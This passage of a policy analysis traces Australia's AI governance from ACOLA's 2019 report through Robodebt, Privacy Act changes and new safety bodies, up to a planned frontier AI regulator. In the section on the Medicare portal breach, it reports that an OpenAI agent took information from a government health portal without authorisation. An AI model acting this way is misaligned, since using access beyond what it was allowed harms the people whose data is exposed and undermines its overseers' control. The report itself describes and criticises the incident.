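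The ruling was closer to Selbst and Powles's position. It also shows that a company can give a useful explanation without explaining how its program works internally, since it can rerun the program with a different income to see how the credit score would have changed. Going further than the EU would now probably mean covering decisions that a human formally makes on a program's advice. The European court had already moved toward this in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

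### Robodebt

In section 3.5.3, on algorithms in social services, Walsh and colleagues say that chapter 4 will discuss Australia's experience of automated debt recovery. Chapter 4 does not discuss it, and the one passing mention of the scheme, known as Robodebt, is in a list of public concerns in chapter 6. This omission is serious because Robodebt was still running in July 2019, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee had both reported on it two years earlier.

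The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It divided a person's annual earnings from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Unless she could disprove this with old payslips, the government would send her a debt notice.

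Social security law based entitlement on people's earnings in each fortnight, so an average proved nothing unless their pay had been steady. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Department of Social Services lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but that Cabinet received a proposal stating that no change in the law was needed. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

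Existing law therefore forbade Robodebt, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. The difficulties with accountability that the report describes had little to do with this. Anyone can explain averaging in a sentence, so the system was not a black box. The federal government had also had 27 principles on automated decisions since 2004, according to chapter 7 of the report. They reserved automation for cases in which the facts were already established, but Robodebt used it in place of establishing the facts.

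People could appeal, and from 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not contest these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, and kept using the method against everyone else. Human review might have helped more than appeals, because the scheme saved money largely by removing the staff who used to obtain pay records from employers.

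ACOLA was right that existing law could set the standard. But the remedies under that law mostly help one person overturn one decision, and an agency can lose many such cases without changing its system. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It wanted plain-language notice, a clear path to review, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023, and a year later the Attorney-General's Department was consulting on a framework.

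### From mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan

In September 2024 the industry department published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Two of the guardrails closely matched ACOLA's remedies. They would require organisations to tell people when AI was making decisions about them and to give them a way to challenge the outcome. The paper offered three legal options: amending existing laws one sector at a time, passing a framework law that would adapt them together, or passing a single AI act. The first was the closest to ACOLA's position.

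The government chose none of them. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished looking for gaps in existing law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) followed on 2 December. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quotes the plan's central commitment that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* calls this approach "light-touch", with no standalone AI act or mandatory guardrails.

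In *Who exactly will benefit?*, published the same day, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal". They took the plan's main goal to be economic and thought avoiding big legal changes made sense given that goal. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports warnings from legal and academic experts that existing law leaves organisations exposed to new risks, particularly in automated decision-making. Supporters praised the focus on innovation.

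The plan reads much like ACOLA's executive summary, and both leave the gaps to be dealt with later. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources promises "ongoing review and adaptation of laws", but under a disclaimer at the front, the document does not commit the government to any particular course of action. That promise gives little basis for holding ministers to the second half of ACOLA's formula, modifying the law where necessary. A consumer safety package followed in July 2026, and in November the government turned to standards and a regulator for frontier AI, the most capable models.

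### The Privacy Act duty

One gap does close slightly on 10 December 2026, when a change that Parliament made to the Privacy Act in 2024 takes effect. It requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making* sets out three conditions that trigger the duty:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
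2. The decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The first condition is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it can cover a program that only advises a human. The duty binds government agencies as well as companies. As Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, it also applies to decisions made after it begins, even if the organisation collected the data years earlier. In its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), the privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked how it should explain the duty. MinterEllison, in *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026), expected guidance by September, which would leave organisations about three months to prepare.

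The required disclosures are fairly general. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists them as the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially. The duty to disclose does not entitle anyone to an explanation of their own case, a human reviewer or an appeal. A government review of the Privacy Act had proposed a right to ask for meaningful information about how automated decisions are made. The government agreed to the proposal in 2023, but the 2024 amendments left it out.

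The duty therefore provides a weak form of notice, one of ACOLA's four remedies, because it puts the information in a document that consumers often do not read, as Walsh and colleagues observed in 2019. Had the duty applied in 2016, the welfare agency would have had to disclose that a program used income data to help decide who owed money, but not that the program divided by 26.

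## The proposal for an independently led AI body

ACOLA left the survey of gaps in existing law to others. In section 5.4, Walsh and colleagues suggest an independent body that could "identify key areas for regulation and response". Key finding 6 appears to describe the same body but with a different job, supplying the skills and leadership "to develop AI technologies". The body could be a new institute or an existing organisation with a larger remit.

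Key finding 6 lists the proposed body's participants as coming from government, academia and "the public and private sectors", which leaves out anyone who takes part as a citizen rather than on behalf of an employer. Section 5.4 adds "the public" but doesn't specify who would represent it.

Walsh and colleagues never define "independently led", which could mean independent of ministers, of the AI industry or of both. Taken literally, the phrase requires less than full independence, since a government could fund and house the body as long as its head did not take orders from a minister.

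Section 5.4 asks for consideration of four steps:

1. The government supports an AI institute that researches legal, ethical and other issues.
2. From that work, the government helps to develop an overarching set of values and principles.
3. Those principles lead to guidelines that departments and industries can use when they write regulations.
4. Where appropriate, individual industries get rules for the particular problems AI creates there.

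Under the proposal, binding rules would come last, and only in industries that turn out to need them, which fits ACOLA's preference for existing law. The government published its eight ethics principles about three months after the report came out, without waiting for a new institute to do the research.

### An institute, an overseer or a regulator

Most of key finding 6 describes a research institute and meeting place where researchers, developers and policy experts would work on long-term projects about human rights, psychology, regulation, industrial relations and business. They would also train and exchange staff, share resources and develop cyber-physical systems. Such an institute needs funding and capable staff but does not need legal powers.

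The executive summary and parts of section 5.4 describe the body as also overseeing how other organisations design, develop and use AI. This is harder without legislation, because an overseer needs to see companies' systems and records, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

According to one sentence in section 5.4, the body's functions "could include rule making, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution". Those powers would make it a regulator, and it would need an act of Parliament to have them. Key finding 6 includes none of the four functions. The key findings went through the synthesis workshop, so the institute is the version ACOLA most clearly endorsed.

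Walsh and colleagues compare the proposed body with organisations that differ too much to show what kind of body it would be. They twice call the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) "a similar body". ACMA is a statutory regulator that licenses broadcasters, investigates breaches and can ask a court to impose penalties. Data61 does research and builds products with companies, but has no authority over them. Standards Australia is a private, not-for-profit company whose technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. New Zealand's AI Forum is an industry-led association, with members from universities and government, that mainly encourages people to develop and use AI.

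The working group suggests expanding Data61 and Standards Australia, but neither could enforce anything without new legislation. ACMA has enforcement powers, but the group does not suggest expanding it. ACMA also deals with a recognisable industry, many of whose members need a licence, whereas a general AI regulator would have to deal with banks, hospitals, police forces and anyone else who bought AI software.

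The report leaves most practical questions open. It describes the body as "government-supported" but gives almost no other detail about funding. It does not specify who would appoint the head, how long the appointment would last, or whether the body could publish advice that a minister disliked.

The report also does not explain how the body would both promote and regulate AI. Under key finding 6, Australia would help start-ups to commercialise their work and would export proven technologies. Under section 5.4, the body would protect human rights "and at the same time foster technological innovation". These aims can conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the agency in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion had weakened regulation. Walsh and colleagues want a governance model that uses the private sector's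 "insight and influence", but they propose no safeguard against the sector having too much influence.

### Box 25 and the case against a central authority

In Box 25, two pages before section 5.4, the working group advises against a central authority for appeals against automated decisions. Strictly, this contradicts only the words "dispute resolution", since a research institute would not hear appeals. But by the same reasoning, if AI is used in too many fields for one organisation to handle the complaints, it is probably used in too many for one organisation to write and enforce all the rules.

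The two passages are consistent if the new body researches, advises and coordinates, while regulators who already know banking or medicine make and enforce the rules. The four steps support this reading, as does the national framework, which relies on existing institutions. The sentence about rule making and enforcement must then be dropped or limited to matters that no existing regulator covers. Training very capable general-purpose models might be one such matter, though the working group had little reason to consider it in 2019.

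### The Human Rights Commission's two proposals

Section 5.4 of ACOLA's report attributes the phrase "responsible innovation" to a 2018 publication by the Australian Human Rights Commission. In January 2019 the Commission and the World Economic Forum proposed a Responsible Innovation Organisation in a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership*, and asked the public whether Australia needed one. ACOLA's report, published six months later, does not use that name for its proposed body, but the idea probably came from the Commission, which had contributed to the study.

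The Commission's final report, in May 2021, made a more definite proposal. It recommended an AI Safety Commissioner as an independent statutory office. The Commissioner would monitor how organisations used AI, advise policymakers, issue guidance on complying with the law and help existing regulators build technical skills. Those regulators would remain responsible for enforcement.

The government did not create the office, but its design was better than ACOLA's. A statutory office has some legal protection from ministers, and the Commissioner would not have had to promote start-ups. The design also avoided the problem in Box 25 by leaving enforcement with the bodies already responsible for it.

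### The National AI Centre and the AI Safety Institute

The government first set up a National AI Centre, which it announced in its 2021 action plan and opened that December inside Data61. The Centre moved to the industry department in July 2024. It brings together businesses, researchers and officials, helps companies adopt AI and publishes voluntary guidance on doing so responsibly. It is Australia's closest equivalent to the meeting place ACOLA proposed, but it is now part of a department, so it is not independently led.

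Four years later, ministers announced the Australian AI Safety Institute. MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025) summarises their statement of 25 November 2025, in which they promised that the institute would monitor and test emerging AI and share information about its risks. The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute would be key to identifying areas for greater regulation. This role is nearly the same as the first function in section 5.4.

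Britain and the United States had announced similar institutes in 2023, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned for Australia's institute to join an international network of them. Its resemblance to the body ACOLA proposed is therefore not evidence that ACOLA influenced the decision to create it.

Early advice to the government was mostly about resources. In Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, Alexander Saeri, who researches AI risk at the University of Queensland and MIT, said the institute would need money for staff and computing power to test frontier systems. By July 2026 the institute had begun this testing, according to a joint ministerial release from the Attorney-General's Department. It had also formed research partnerships with CSIRO, including on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), and finished a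 project on the risks of several AI agents interacting.

That month Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the institute had only recently gained a general manager. Fraser also thought that the safety priorities ministers had just announced were mostly old initiatives the government had put off for months or years.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, took information without authorisation from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the incident as the first of its kind and reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

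Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The government may also have been slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

The government ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Many of the commitments are weaker than they sound. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), officials are to consider time limits for reporting incidents, but the recommendations do not create a duty to report.

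The review also asked agencies to consider changing the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one option, a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would still have to establish which steps were reasonable, but they would not have to show that the company intended the harm, which would deal with part of the problem ACOLA raised about black-box systems.

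### The regulator announced in November 2026

On the same day, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counts six duties. They include requirements to:

- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment
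- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- publish safety and security frameworks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

Companies could face "significant penalties" if they breached their safety and security obligations, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The two would work together on technical oversight and compliance, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

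The breach changed plans the government had already begun. In April, ministers were still relying on existing law, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). In July, before ministers knew about the breach, the Prime Minister's department set up an office to design and legislate national AI standards. PM&C's *Office of AI* mentions energy and water rules for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the planned laws were also likely to require companies to report breaches.

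Albanese called Australia a "first mover". That may be fair for a dedicated frontier AI regulator, but the duties are not new. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The government has not said how large the penalties would be or when it will introduce the frontier legislation, although Albanese promised in *Press conference*, after a meeting with state and territory leaders, that Parliament would legislate national AI laws early in 2027. The government defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. This definition will need a firmer test, because the cutting edge moves every few months and a company has to know whether the law applies to it. Neither ABC News nor White mentions the regulator's legal form, its budget or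 who would appoint its head, questions that ACOLA also left open in 2019.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked who would do the testing. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive said. The society has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because companies could easily mislead an evaluator who lacked the skills to test their models.

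### ACOLA's functions and Australia's bodies

By December 2026 Australia had divided most of the functions that ACOLA had suggested for one body among several.

| Function in ACOLA's report | Who has it | Difference from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI's effects | AI Safety Institute, with CSIRO and others | Mostly technical safety, with less on work, psychology or rights |
| Meeting place | National AI Centre | Part of a department; concentrates on business adoption |
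| Finding gaps in regulation | AI Safety Institute and Office of AI | Both belong to departments |
| Principles and guidelines | Industry department, including the National AI Centre | Written without the institute ACOLA wanted |
| Oversight of design and use | AI Safety Institute and planned regulator | Powers to compel cooperation would cover frontier companies only |
| Rule making | Parliament, with the Office of AI designing the standards | The regulator would enforce standards set in legislation |
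| Monitoring and enforcement | Existing regulators; planned AI safety regulator | The new regulator would cover frontier companies only |
| Dispute resolution | Existing regulators, tribunals and courts | No new central authority, as Box 25 advised |
| International engagement | AI Safety Institute and Standards Australia | Shared between a public and a private body |

Splitting the work partly separates enforcement from promotion, because the regulator would enforce the rules and the National AI Centre would encourage adoption. Testing is less separate from promotion, because the AI Safety Institute is in the same department as the Centre, under a minister whose job includes building up the AI industry. If the institute produced an assessment that threatened a large investment, it would have less protection from pressure than the statutory office the Human Rights Commission recommended.

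The new regulator would also not cover most of the harms that led ACOLA and the Commission to ask for oversight. Neither Robodebt nor the New South Wales police list involved a frontier model. The Attorney-General is still developing the separate framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Until it is in force, someone who receives a wrong debt notice will have to rely on the agency's own review and then the Administrative Review Tribunal.
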